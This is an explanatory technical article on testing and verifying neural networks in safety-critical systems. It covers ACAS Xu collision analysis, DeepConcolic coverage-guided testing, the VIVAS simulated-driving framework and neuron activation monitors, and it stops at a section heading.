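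Random simulation would have found some of these collisions, but not the most informative ones. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of about 17 collisions per batch. For aircraft that were still losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The fastest drone to collide in those simulations flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

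The simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly, whereas real traffic may seldom produce the dangerous combinations. Engineers usually judge collision avoidance systems by whether they reduce the total number of collisions, and a system can do that while still causing some itself. In the case of the drone that turns back, the advice is at fault, because the intruder in this analysis flies in a straight line. No collision avoidance system could guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvred to hit the drone. The finding concerns an early prototype and is not direct evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

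Bak and Tran also proved safety for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it has two limits. First, the analysis checks for collisions only once per second, and two fast aircraft flying towards each other can cross the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. Second, the proof holds for the system with rounded inputs, not for the original networks. To rely on it, engineers would have to build the rounding into the aircraft, which would make the network behave like a large lookup table again.

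## DeepConcolic: generating test cases by symbolic analysis

A complete verifier must account for every combination of active and inactive neurons that the inputs allow. Concolic testing encodes a network in much the same way but examines one combination at a time and produces test cases instead of a proof.

"Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Tools such as DART and CUTE introduced the method for ordinary software in 2005. A concolic tool runs a program on an actual input and records which path it takes. It then picks a different path, encodes that path as a formula and uses a constraint solver to find an input that follows it. The tool runs the program on the new input and repeats the process. It encodes only the path it has picked, whereas King's EFFIGY forked at every branch that could go either way.

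Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied the method to neural networks in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, using a tool called DeepConcolic. They expected it to suit networks for two reasons. An image classifier can take tens of thousands of pixel values as input, so random tests cover very few of the possible inputs. Every ReLU also adds a branch, so a network has far too many paths for a tool to encode them all.

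### What the tests must reach

An input's *activation pattern* is the on-or-off state of every hidden neuron when the network processes that input, and it is the counterpart of a path through a program. An ACAS Xu network could have up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, far more than any test suite can exercise. Testers therefore choose a *coverage criterion*, which defines a list of requirements, each a behaviour that the tests must exercise. A suite's coverage is the share of these requirements that it meets.

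The simplest criterion is *neuron coverage*, which Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, modelled on the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. Let u_n(x) be the value of neuron n before its ReLU on input x. DeepConcolic counts the neuron as active if this value is zero or more, so neuron coverage has one requirement for each hidden neuron n:

some test x in the suite has u_n(x) ≥ 0

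*Sign-sign coverage* is stricter. It adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation and automotive standards prescribe for safety-critical software. If a program contains the decision "if A and B", MC/DC demands tests showing that A alone can change the outcome, and likewise B. Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. For every neuron i in one hidden layer and every neuron j in the next, the suite must contain two tests x and y such that:

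- neuron i is active on exactly one of x and y;
- neuron j is active on exactly one of x and y;
- every other neuron in i's layer has the same state on both.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 requirements for neuron coverage and 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 for sign-sign coverage. DeepConcolic also supports *neuron boundary coverage*, which requires tests that push each neuron's value above a given upper bound and tests that push it below a given lower bound. Testers usually take these bounds from the range of values seen in training.

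### One round of the loop

An invented network with two inputs, p and q, both between 0 and 1, is enough to follow the tool through a round. It has two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

A = ReLU(p − q)
B = ReLU(p + q − 1)
C = ReLU(B − A − 0.2)

The suite starts with a single test, p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, and the criterion is neuron coverage.

1. *List the requirements.* There are three: activate A, activate B and activate C.
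2. *Run the existing tests.* Before their ReLUs, the neurons have the values 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4. A and B are active and C is not, so coverage is two thirds.
3. *Pick the test closest to meeting an unmet requirement.* For neuron coverage, this is the test on which an uncovered neuron comes nearest to activating. Typical values differ in size from layer to layer, so DeepConcolic rescales them before comparing. Here there is only one candidate, with C at −0.4.
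4. *Fix the activation pattern and flip one neuron.* A and B must stay active, as they are on the chosen test, and C must become active. In a larger network, the other neurons in C's layer and all later ones would be free.
5. *Solve a linear program for the nearest new input.* With A and B active, the value of C before its ReLU is (p + q − 1) − (p − q) − 0.2, or 2q − 1.2. The solver minimises the larger of the changes in p and q, subject to p − q ≥ 0, p + q − 1 ≥ 0 and 2q − 1.2 ≥ 0. One solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, a change of 0.2.
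6. *Check that the input is valid.* It must lie within a set distance of some input whose correct label is known, such as a training image. If it does not, the tool tries again until it has used up its budget for that requirement, and then records a failure.

The new test activates C and brings neuron coverage to 100%. When DeepConcolic has no requirements left to try, it passes the test suite to a *robustness oracle*, which compares the network's label for each test with its label for the nearest known input. If the two labels differ, the test is an *adversarial example*, a slightly altered input that changes the network's answer.

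For sign-sign coverage, the tool would flip two neurons together. For instance, the input p = 0.5, q = 0.8 switches A off and C on while B stays active. Paired with the original test, this input meets the requirement for A and C.

Fixing the pattern makes the problem linear. Every value is then a weighted sum of the inputs, as in each half of the brake controller's case split, and the conditions for staying in the pattern are linear inequalities. Sun and colleagues note that deciding whether any suite can meet a given requirement is NP-complete, but a linear program for one pattern can be solved in polynomial time. The distance must also be linear, which rules out ordinary Euclidean distance but allows the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value. For the L₀ norm, which counts how many pixels have changed, DeepConcolic uses a separate optimisation method.

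The shortcut can miss inputs that meet a requirement. If the suite also contains the test p = 0.4, q = 0.3, the tool would start from it instead, because C is −0.3 there, which is closer to zero than −0.4. But B is inactive on this test, and when A is active and B is inactive, C equals −(p − q) − 0.2, which never rises above −0.2. The linear program then has no solution even though p = 0.8, q = 0.6 activates C, so a failed attempt does not prove that a requirement cannot be met.

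### The results of 2018

Sun and colleagues tested classifiers for two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with a time limit of 12 hours. Starting from a single image and using the L∞ norm, DeepConcolic reached neuron coverage of 97.60% on MNIST and 84.98% on CIFAR-10. With the L₀ norm, it reached 95.91% and 98.63%. The tool from *DeepXplore* reached between 77.56% and 83.25%, depending on the dataset and the kind of image change it could make, but it finished in seconds. It follows gradients towards inputs on which networks disagree, so it needs more than one, whereas DeepConcolic needs only the network under test.

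Few of the generated tests were adversarial. The table gives their share under each criterion.

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L₀ | CIFAR-10, L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | too slow | too slow |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Some of the adversarial images differed from the original by the smallest possible amount, either one pixel or one step of brightness out of 255. Tests for the strictest criterion, which covered only a subset of the neurons, produced the fewest adversarial images, even though they started from 1,000 images instead of one. On MNIST, the two neuron-coverage runs reached almost the same coverage, but their shares of adversarial tests differed by a factor of 26. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria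 under several distance measures. The results suggest that the share of adversarial tests depends more on how the tool changes an image than on how many neurons the tests cover. The experiments can't settle this, because they include no search that makes equally small changes while ignoring coverage.

DeepConcolic had a clearer advantage in a test of *Lipschitz continuity*. A network has Lipschitz constant c if the distance between its responses to two inputs is never more than c times the distance between the inputs. A large ratio of the first distance to the second means that a small change to the image can have a large effect. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs of nearby inputs produced ratios no higher than 3.23, while DeepConcolic found ratios up to 10.38 by using optimisation to move one input of the pair and then the other. The pair with ratio 10.38 shows that the constant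 cannot be lower than that, but only a bound over all pairs could show that no ratio is higher.

The linear programs are slow to solve. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, run the tool on a classifier of clothing images with about 155,000 parameters. To keep ten iterations under 15 minutes, they restrict neuron coverage to the first layer of ReLUs. The ten resulting tests raise that layer's coverage by 75 neurons, from 37.49% to 37.84%, and none is adversarial. For sign-sign coverage, a typical program has more than 100,000 constraints. Even with a faster commercial solver, ten iterations produce three tests and raise coverage from zero to 0.0034%. At that rate, reaching 1% would take about three days if every ten iterations took 15 minutes.

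### Does higher coverage mean better testing?

Pei and colleagues justified neuron coverage by analogy with line coverage in ordinary software, where a test suite can't reveal a bug in a statement it never executes. They counted neurons because practically every input to a network runs the same few lines of code, which makes line coverage useless. But a neuron is a poor counterpart to a statement. Most neurons take part in the response to many different inputs, so activating a neuron once is little evidence of what it contributes at other times.

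The criterion can also be very easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and reports that corner-case behaviour still remained to be found. By contrast, Pei and colleagues measured coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks with the complete MNIST test set of 10,000 images. Coverage depends on the network and on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, so a percentage means little unless both are known. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at zero, while Pei and colleagues set it at 0.25 in one experiment.

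A more serious objection is that coverage tracks defects poorly. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether generating tests for higher coverage helps to find errors, keeps the images natural and produces a balanced spread of predicted classes. Their results cast doubt on coverage as a target and suggested that pursuing it can worsen these qualities.

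*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, reports that later studies mostly agree. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage whatever they contain, so Yan and colleagues compared suites of equal size with different proportions of adversarial images. They found no positive correlation between neuron coverage and error detection. Li and colleagues had already found in 2019 that high-coverage suites reveal errors largely because their generators are designed to find adversarial inputs. On natural images, they found no significant correlation between coverage and misclassification. Dong and colleagues found only a weak correlation between coverage and robustness.

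Some evidence does favour coverage-guided testing. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, neuron coverage rose with the number of image classes in a suite, at least while that number was small, so it measures a kind of variety. In other experiments, attacks that follow the network's gradient towards an error found more errors than coverage-guided generators did, but retraining on the attacks' images did not remove the errors that the coverage-guided tests had exposed. The two approaches seem to find different weaknesses, which is a reason to use coverage-guided tests as a supplement, but not to treat a high coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

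Researchers were still debating coverage criteria in January 2026, when *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* critically reviewed a newer criterion that scores whole layers instead of single neurons.

### Covering features and situations instead

One reply to these objections is to keep the method and change what it covers. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, argue that the meaningful units of a network are the features its layers have learned, which usually involve many neurons at once. They extended DeepConcolic accordingly:

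- They run the training data through the network and use a standard statistical technique, such as principal component analysis, to summarise each layer's values in a few dimensions. Each dimension stands for one learned feature.
- They divide the range of each feature into intervals. *Feature coverage* is the share of these intervals that the tests exercise often enough.
- They link the features of neighbouring layers in a Bayesian network, a table-based model of how likely each interval is given the intervals in the layer before. A second criterion asks whether the tests exercise these combinations.

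The summaries are weighted sums of neuron values, so requiring a feature to lie in a given interval takes two linear inequalities, and a linear program can still search for a suitable input. This program is looser than the original because it lets a neuron's output exceed the value the ReLU would give, though not fall below it. A solution may therefore not behave as intended in the real network. The tool has to run the network on the input to check, and Berthier and colleagues report that the result often misses the target interval.

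The experiments used small digit classifiers. In 360 runs aimed at feature coverage, between 10% and 60% of iterations produced a new test, and coverage often stayed level for long stretches. Most adversarial examples came from runs whose targets included intervals that no training image had reached, which suggests where to look for failures. But the experiments do not test whether suites with high feature coverage reveal more defects than suites with low coverage, so the main objection remains unanswered.

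The evidence is somewhat better for *surprise coverage*. This criterion measures how far a test's neuron values depart from those seen in training, and it requires tests across the whole range, from familiar to strange. In several of the studies that Guo and colleagues review, it tracked errors better than neuron coverage did. But it was less sensitive to the variety of classes, and none of the early criteria did well on both counts.

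Other criteria do not depend on the network's internals. For automated driving, Neelofar and colleagues select the scenario features that matter most for safety, place all scenarios on a two-dimensional map and measure how much of the map the tests span. An engineer can interpret a gap in the map as a kind of situation that nobody has tested, but can hardly interpret an inactive neuron that way. The measure depends on choosing the right features, and it applies more to tests of whole systems than to tests of a classifier alone.

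Guo and colleagues argue that a shallow representation of network behaviour limits the effectiveness of concolic testing. They say that networks lack explicit control flow, which makes the symbolic encoding ambiguous, and that the encodings scale badly to large models. The tutorial's running times support the point about scale. The claim of ambiguity is less convincing, because for a fixed activation pattern the linear program describes a ReLU network exactly, apart from rounding. A better solver would produce the tests faster, but it would still be unclear why a particular neuron's state should matter for safety.

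### A generated suite is not a proof

The brake controller example shows that full coverage is not a proof. The two tests the controller passed earlier, d = 0.1, v = 0.8 and d = 0.25, v = 0.9, form a suite with 100% neuron coverage and exercise both activation patterns that can occur in the rectangle. Yet the known counterexample, d = 0.3, v = 0.5, has the same activation pattern as the second test.

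Each of DeepConcolic's linear programs describes a whole region of inputs, as a verifier's cases do, but the tool takes only one point from each region as a test input. Passing the test suite therefore shows only that the network gave acceptable answers on those inputs.

The suite also does not provide a failure rate. On MNIST, 13.93% of the tests were adversarial, but this does not mean that the classifier would fail on 14% of images in use, because the solver chose the tests for their effect on neurons rather than sampling them from the images the classifier would receive. For the same reason, a suite without failures does not support the kind of statistical estimate that random sampling from the operating domain would allow.

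Failed tests are stronger evidence, since anyone can rerun them, but they need checking too. The oracle treats a slightly changed image as still belonging to the same class. In the 2018 experiments, a test could count as adversarial with up to 100 changed pixels, and an MNIST image has only 784. Guo and colleagues cite a study by Riccio and colleagues in which test generators frequently produced images that no longer matched their intended label. In such a case, the oracle may report a failure when the network is right. The oracle also checks only robustness, so a safety constraint such as the one on the brake command would need its own oracle.

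The usual argument for accepting these limits is that testing scales better than verification. In their tutorial, Berthier and colleagues acknowledge that verification gives mathematical guarantees, but say that verifiers cannot handle the networks that testing can. That argument has weakened since 2021. α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for the VGG16 classifier, which has nearly 900 times as many parameters as the tutorial's network. Developers of a small classifier can therefore reasonably try a verifier before spending hours solving linear programs for coverage.

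Generated tests remain useful when a verifier runs out of time and after retraining. Retraining changes how the neurons respond, so the earlier coverage figure and any proof no longer apply, but developers can rerun the stored tests on the new network within seconds.

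## Simulated driving: scenarios from a symbolic model, verdicts from a monitor

A driving system makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes what its sensors receive next, so a tester can't judge each decision separately as they could with an image classifier. Bak and Tran could search this kind of feedback loop backwards from collisions because the ACAS Xu networks take only five numbers as input. For a car with cameras and laser scanners, the same search would have to cover every scene the sensors could record. Developers therefore usually run the whole system in a simulator. They have to choose which traffic situations to simulate and find a way to judge thousands of runs without watching them all.

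VIVAS, a framework that automates both tasks, began as a twelve-month project for the European Space Agency that ended in April 2023. The Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) in Trento designed it for space robots. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) apply it to cars in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. They use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test four learned driving agents from CARLA's public competition: InterFuser, TCP, TF++ and LAV.

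### A highway small enough to search

A symbolic model, written for the model checker nuXmv, describes the traffic. It contains three cars on a three-lane highway, and time advances in one-second steps. Each car is a point with a position, a speed and a lane. The test car stays in the middle lane, cruises at 5 metres per second and brakes when it would otherwise hit the car in front. The other two can drive at up to 12 metres per second and may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits.

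The model rules out collisions by requiring two cars in the same lane to always be more than 7 metres apart. The method can still find crashes because the model only has to supply manoeuvres that a competent driver could handle, and the simulation then shows whether the learned agent handles them.

To describe a traffic situation, Goyal and colleagues place a grid around the test car:

| | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
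|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Level | 4 | test car | 5 |
| Behind | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The cells ahead move further away as the test car speeds up. Cell 1, for example, starts one braking distance plus 7 metres ahead and is 14 metres long. At a speed of 5 metres per second and a braking deceleration of 4.6 m/s², the braking distance is 5² / (2 × 4.6), or about 2.7 metres, so the cell extends from 9.7 to 23.7 metres ahead.

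An *abstract scenario* is a sequence of two situations, in which the other cars first occupy one pair of cells and later another. Two cars and eight cells give 64 situations, and therefore 64 × 64 = 4,096 scenarios. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of these as interesting and explain that they removed symmetrical cases. But swapping the two cars and mirroring left and right would still leave at least 1,024 scenarios, so the further cut to 144 must reflect their judgement of what is worth testing.

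The coverage criterion has two levels. *Abstract coverage* is the share of the 144 scenarios for which the model checker finds an execution. *Concrete coverage* is the share that at least one simulation reproduces. Both count traffic situations, whereas DeepConcolic's criteria count the states of neurons.

### One scenario from abstract trace to verdict

In one of the 144 scenarios, car 1 is ahead of the test car on the left and car 2 is level with it on the right. Later, both cars are ahead of the test car in its own lane. VIVAS handles this scenario as follows.

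1. *Ask for the opposite.* The model checker receives the claim that this sequence never happens. In temporal logic, with F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step", the claim is

   ¬F(car1 = 1 ∧ car2 = 5 ∧ X F(car1 = 2 ∧ car2 = 2))

The claim is false in the model, and the counterexample is the abstract trace the tester wants. The trace lists every car's position, speed and lane at each second.

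2. *Turn the trace into a script.* VIVAS translates each step for the other two cars into a command for CARLA, such as driving 2.6 metres at 3 metres per second, changing lanes over 12 metres or standing still for a second. It takes only the starting point of the test car from the trace and gives it a goal 200 metres down the road. The learned agent decides everything else.

3. *Vary the details.* Each abstract scenario becomes 12 simulations, with four kinds of weather and three starting positions for the other cars: level with the test car, 4 metres behind it or 4 metres ahead.

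4. *Simulate.* In one of the 12 runs, InterFuser drives on a rainy night and the other cars start level with it. Car 1 pulls ahead and moves into the middle lane. Car 2 then cuts in from the right at close range. InterFuser has located car 1 correctly, but it still computes a safe path forward and keeps the throttle at 0.75 after car 2 has entered its lane. It brakes only after hitting car 2.

5. *Translate the recording back.* VIVAS converts the recorded positions into grid cells. It lengthens each cell by 3 metres at both ends, because cars in CARLA are boxes and not points.

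6. *Judge the trace.* An offline monitor checks two properties: "always no crash" and "eventually the goal". The collision violates the first. The monitor also checks whether the planned sequence occurred. It did, because both other cars ended up ahead in the middle lane, although only after the collision.

The verdict is a failure in the intended scenario. The same scenario caused no crash in the other three kinds of weather.

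Under the three-valued verdicts, a goal not yet reached and a drive without a crash would both stay undecided, so the experiments end each run and decide then. The test car fails the goal requirement if it has not reached its goal within 100 seconds of simulated time, and it passes the no-crash requirement if it has not crashed by the end of the run. These rules are reasonable for a test, but each verdict applies only to one bounded run.

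### What 6,912 simulations found

The model checker produced all 144 abstract scenarios, although two needed more than the planned limit of 1,000 seconds. Each agent drove 12 simulations per scenario, or 1,728 in total, and each simulation took five to ten minutes. The table counts only crashes into a car in front, because Goyal and colleagues do not blame the test car when another car hits it from behind.

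| Agent | Scenarios reproduced, of 144 | Runs that reproduced the scenario | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the goal | Scenarios reproduced with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 229 | 32 |
| TF++ | 86 | 610 | 228 | 230 | 24 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1,020 | 1 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 743 | 5 |

TCP has by far the fewest crashes, but it stops whenever another car approaches in the next lane, and it missed its goal in most runs. Stopping helps a car satisfy "always no crash", so without the second property, the monitor would have ranked TCP as the best of the four drivers.

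Concrete coverage also depends partly on the agent. The other cars followed the same scripts in every case, but InterFuser reproduced 90 scenarios and LAV, which changes lanes erratically at the start, reproduced only 35. Low coverage may therefore mean that the agent drove in a way the model did not allow for, and adding scenarios would not necessarily raise it.

The starting position of the other cars mattered more than the weather. InterFuser crashed 160 times when the other cars started 4 metres behind, because they then cut in more closely, but only 55 times when they started level and 38 when they started ahead. Its crashes ranged only from 55 to 69 across weather conditions, with the most at clear noon, supposedly the ideal condition. Goyal and colleagues introduced the three starting positions to compensate for differences between the model and the simulator, and this small adjustment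 became one of the most effective parts of the test.

*Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that tested only InterFuser at clear noon. Its 432 runs reproduced 81 of the 144 scenarios, 25 of them with a crash. The later experiment reproduced 90, but it used four times as many attempts per scenario as well as a better grid, so the increase can't be attributed to the grid alone.

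Neither experiment includes a comparison with randomly placed traffic. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a similar method, also in CARLA. The method starts from driving rules based on Virginia law, such as keeping a safe distance while overtaking a bicycle, and computes the different ways in which the situation a rule describes can arise. In 80 simulations, it produced 12 of 15 feasible variants, while random traffic with ten times as many vehicles produced 5. This is good evidence that symbolic generation reaches specified situations more efficiently, though the experiment did not measure whether the method also finds more violations.

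### The monitor as test oracle

The symbolic part of VIVAS uses the small traffic model to select test scenarios. It does not analyze any neural network, so a tester can replace InterFuser with TCP without changing the formulas. The monitor serves as the test oracle, so runtime verification here takes place on simulated executions before deployment.

Checking whether the planned scenario occurred is as important as checking for crashes. Together the two checks give four possible outcomes, shown here with InterFuser's 1,728 runs:

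| | No crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Planned scenario occurred | 735 | 81 |
| Planned scenario did not occur | 740 | 172 |

An oracle that checked only for crashes would report 1,475 passes, but half of those runs provide no information about the scenario the tester wanted to cover. VIVAS excludes that half from its coverage. It still reports the 172 unplanned crashes, which are also failures, and treats them as a warning that the model may be too imprecise.

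*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor in the same way. A solver plans the positions of the cars, a motion planner drives them, and a monitor rejects any simulation that does not match the written scenario. In the basic experiment, all 70 simulations matched. The success rate is probably higher than that of VIVAS because RoadLogic gives every car waypoints to follow, whereas VIVAS leaves the most important car to a learned agent. But the basic simulations were very similar to one another. When Bartocci and colleagues varied the starting conditions to get more diversity, some simulations no longer matched and others timed out.

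The brake controller's monitor missed a wrong gap reading because it received the same faulty number as the controller. In simulation, CARLA can give the monitor the true positions of all cars, which it would not have on the road, and the monitor can compare them with the agent's estimates. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta use this comparison to locate faults. They write separate *contracts*, statements of what a component must guarantee, for perception and control. The perception contract limits the error in the estimated positions, and the control contract requires braking whenever those positions imply danger.

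Of the 288 runs with InterFuser, 62 ended in a crash. In the dangerous moments just before these crashes, perception violated its contract in 58 cases and control in 52, often both together. Perception also violated its contract in many runs without a crash, so the monitors revealed faults that a collision sensor would have missed.

The experiment also revealed a fault in the monitor. In three of the 62 cases, it wrongly counted a frontal crash when another car had struck the test car from behind and dragged it forward.

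Only one crash was avoidable by Goyal and colleagues' definition, which requires that the gap was still longer than the braking distance at some dangerous moment. In the others, the car in front was already too close. This weakens the case for blaming the learned agent for every crash. However, the calculation assumes braking of 4.6 m/s², and they report elsewhere that some vehicles in CARLA brake at up to 15 m/s². At 5 metres per second, this harder braking would shorten the braking distance from 2.7 metres to about 0.8, so more of the crashes may have been avoidable.

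### Situations the model leaves out

A tester who relies on an abstract model may never try an important situation that the model leaves out. VIVAS's highway has no pedestrians, junctions or broken-down lorries, and the test car drives at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). Complete abstract coverage means only that the model checker found all 144 sequences the researchers had listed.

Goyal and colleagues accept that the quality of the environment model affects the value of the results, but argue that the model of the test car need not be accurate. The monitor checks the recorded run without using that model, so a mistake in it can reduce coverage but can't turn a crash into a pass. The authors add that runs which depart from the plan show where the model needs refinement. They attribute most departures to the agents' speed varying by about 1 metre per second and to vehicles in CARLA accelerating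 and braking much harder than the model allows. They suggest making the other cars react to the test car's position, which their scripting tool did not support. STADA does something similar by continually adjusting the other cars' speeds to keep them near the test car.

The close cut-ins support part of this reply. The model rules them out, but they occurred in CARLA because the simulated cars did not follow the plan exactly. Scenarios generated from a model can therefore lead to a dangerous situation that is missing from the model, provided the simulator can produce it. In CARLA, however, rain affects the camera images but not the tyres, so no run, even one that departs from the plan, could reveal that the car brakes too late on a wet road.

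*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) supports the objection more generally. It points out that traffic can vary in infinitely many ways, and that categories chosen by experts cannot reveal kinds of scenario the experts did not foresee. The grid cells are categories of this sort. Recorded traffic can help, since a kind of scenario that occurs in one in a thousand recordings has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 independent recordings. But the calculation assumes a frequency, and the most dangerous situations may be much rarer.

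Simulation may fail to produce a situation even when the model includes it. Saha and colleagues never produced an overtaking manoeuvre through the opposing lane, because neither of the agents they tested would leave its lane to overtake. The rule for that manoeuvre was therefore never tested, so the results don't show that the agents obey it.

### From the simulator to the road

Goyal and colleagues treat the simulator as the ground truth and do not test whether the simulated crashes would happen on a road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways this can mislead. A simulator can miss failures that would happen in reality, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that would not, which gives false alarms. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed measured the gap between simulation and reality in more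 than one respect, such as sensor data and vehicle dynamics, and even those measurements do not show which differences would change a test's verdict.

How much the gap matters depends on what the test is for. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, reports that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran hundreds of tests with a small robot car and its simulated twin. They similarly found that differences in what the sensors received changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved.

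In VIVAS, perception violated its contract before nearly all of InterFuser's crashes, and perception is the part of the system that simulators reproduce least reliably. The agents did fail in CARLA, the simulator whose competition they entered, but these failures do not show how often a similar system would fail with real cameras.

*Fail2Drive* (2026), another CARLA benchmark, does not claim that its results transfer directly to the road, but it treats stress tests in simulation as a necessary step for comparing how well driving agents cope with unfamiliar situations. On that view, a crash in VIVAS is a reason to investigate, while a pass is only weak evidence of safety on the road.

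Developers can investigate a crash without putting anyone in danger. In *mixed reality*, the car drives on a real track while software inserts virtual obstacles into its real sensor data. This reproduced real failures better than pure simulation did in the robot-car experiments. VIVAS's scenarios would suit this kind of test, since each needs only a straight road, a slow test car and two virtual cars that cut in.

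## Neuron activation monitors: run-time checks without a written specification

Unlike in the simulator, a monitor on a real road does not receive the true positions of other cars. If the car's camera network classifies a lane as empty, the monitor has no correct answer to compare that output with. Engineers also can't write the constraint as a formula, because nobody can define a pedestrian's appearance in pixel values.

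Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan's tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023) lists four indirect ways to detect errors. A monitor can compare the network's output with another sensor, with domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, or with its output for earlier frames. It can also examine the values inside the network that led to the decision.

A classifier usually converts its final scores into probabilities, but these are a poor guide to whether its answer can be trusted, because they can be high even when the input belongs to none of its classes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave a classifier of handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it assigned a digit to around 4,000 of them with a probability of at least 0.95.

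### Storing the patterns behind correct answers

An alternative comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Their monitor uses on-off activation patterns, as DeepConcolic does, but only for one layer close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features. A neuron counts as 1 if its output is above zero and as 0 otherwise. The method has four steps:

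1. After training, run the training images through the network again.
2. For each class, store the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly.
3. Widen each set by adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is the *Hamming distance*.
4. In operation, look up each new pattern in the set for the class that the network has chosen, and warn if it is missing.

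Suppose the monitored layer has four neurons, and the correctly classified pedestrians produced only the patterns 1100 and 1110. The network labels a new image "pedestrian", and the neurons output 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0.2, which gives the pattern 1101. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only the two original patterns, so it warns. With γ = 1, it also accepts 0100, 1000, 1101, 0110, 1010 and 1111, so it does not warn. It would still warn about 0011, which differs from 1110 in three places and from 1100 in all four. With γ = 2, the monitor accepts 14 of the 16 possible patterns, and with γ = 3 it accepts all of them, so it can never warn.

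A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so a widened set can be too large to list. Cheng and colleagues store it in a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph that branches on one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The diagram also makes widening easy. For example, removing the branch on the first neuron of 1100 leaves –100, which covers both 1100 and 0100. Doing this separately for each neuron and combining the results gives the set for γ = 1.

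The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the developers monitor only the neurons that most influence the score of the class in question.

The set includes the pattern of every correctly classified training image, so a warning always means that no such image of that class produced a pattern within distance γ of this one. Cheng and colleagues call this a "sure guarantee" and argue that it makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. But the guarantee covers only the training data, and the network's answer may still be right when the monitor warns.

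### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for MNIST digits and one for German traffic signs. The digit monitor covered all 40 neurons of the classifier's last hidden layer. For traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in the monitored layer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

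| Monitor | γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were real errors | Errors flagged per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 19 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 333 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% | 292 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 292 |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 250 |

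The digit classifier makes 119 errors per 10,000 images. With γ = 0, the monitor flags 82 of them, along with 684 correct answers. With γ = 2, it flags only 41 correct answers but misses 100 of the 119 errors. Cheng and colleagues stress that the monitor with γ = 2 gives no warning on 99.4% of images and that nearly a third of its warnings are real errors. That is a much higher proportion than the 1.19% error rate across all images, but a monitor that misses 84% of errors can't be the main protection against them.

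The stop-sign monitor does better. Between γ = 0 and γ = 3, its warnings fall by a factor of seven, while the errors it flags fall by only a quarter. However, all the percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images. If that was the sample size, 54.54% represents 6 errors among 11 warnings, which is too few to rely on.

To choose γ, developers widen the set step by step and watch how often warnings on a labelled validation set coincide with errors. How well the chosen value works depends on how closely those images match the ones the network processes in use. If conditions change, unseen patterns should become more frequent, and Cheng and colleagues suggest treating this increase as a sign that the network needs updating.

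### Ranges of values instead of on and off

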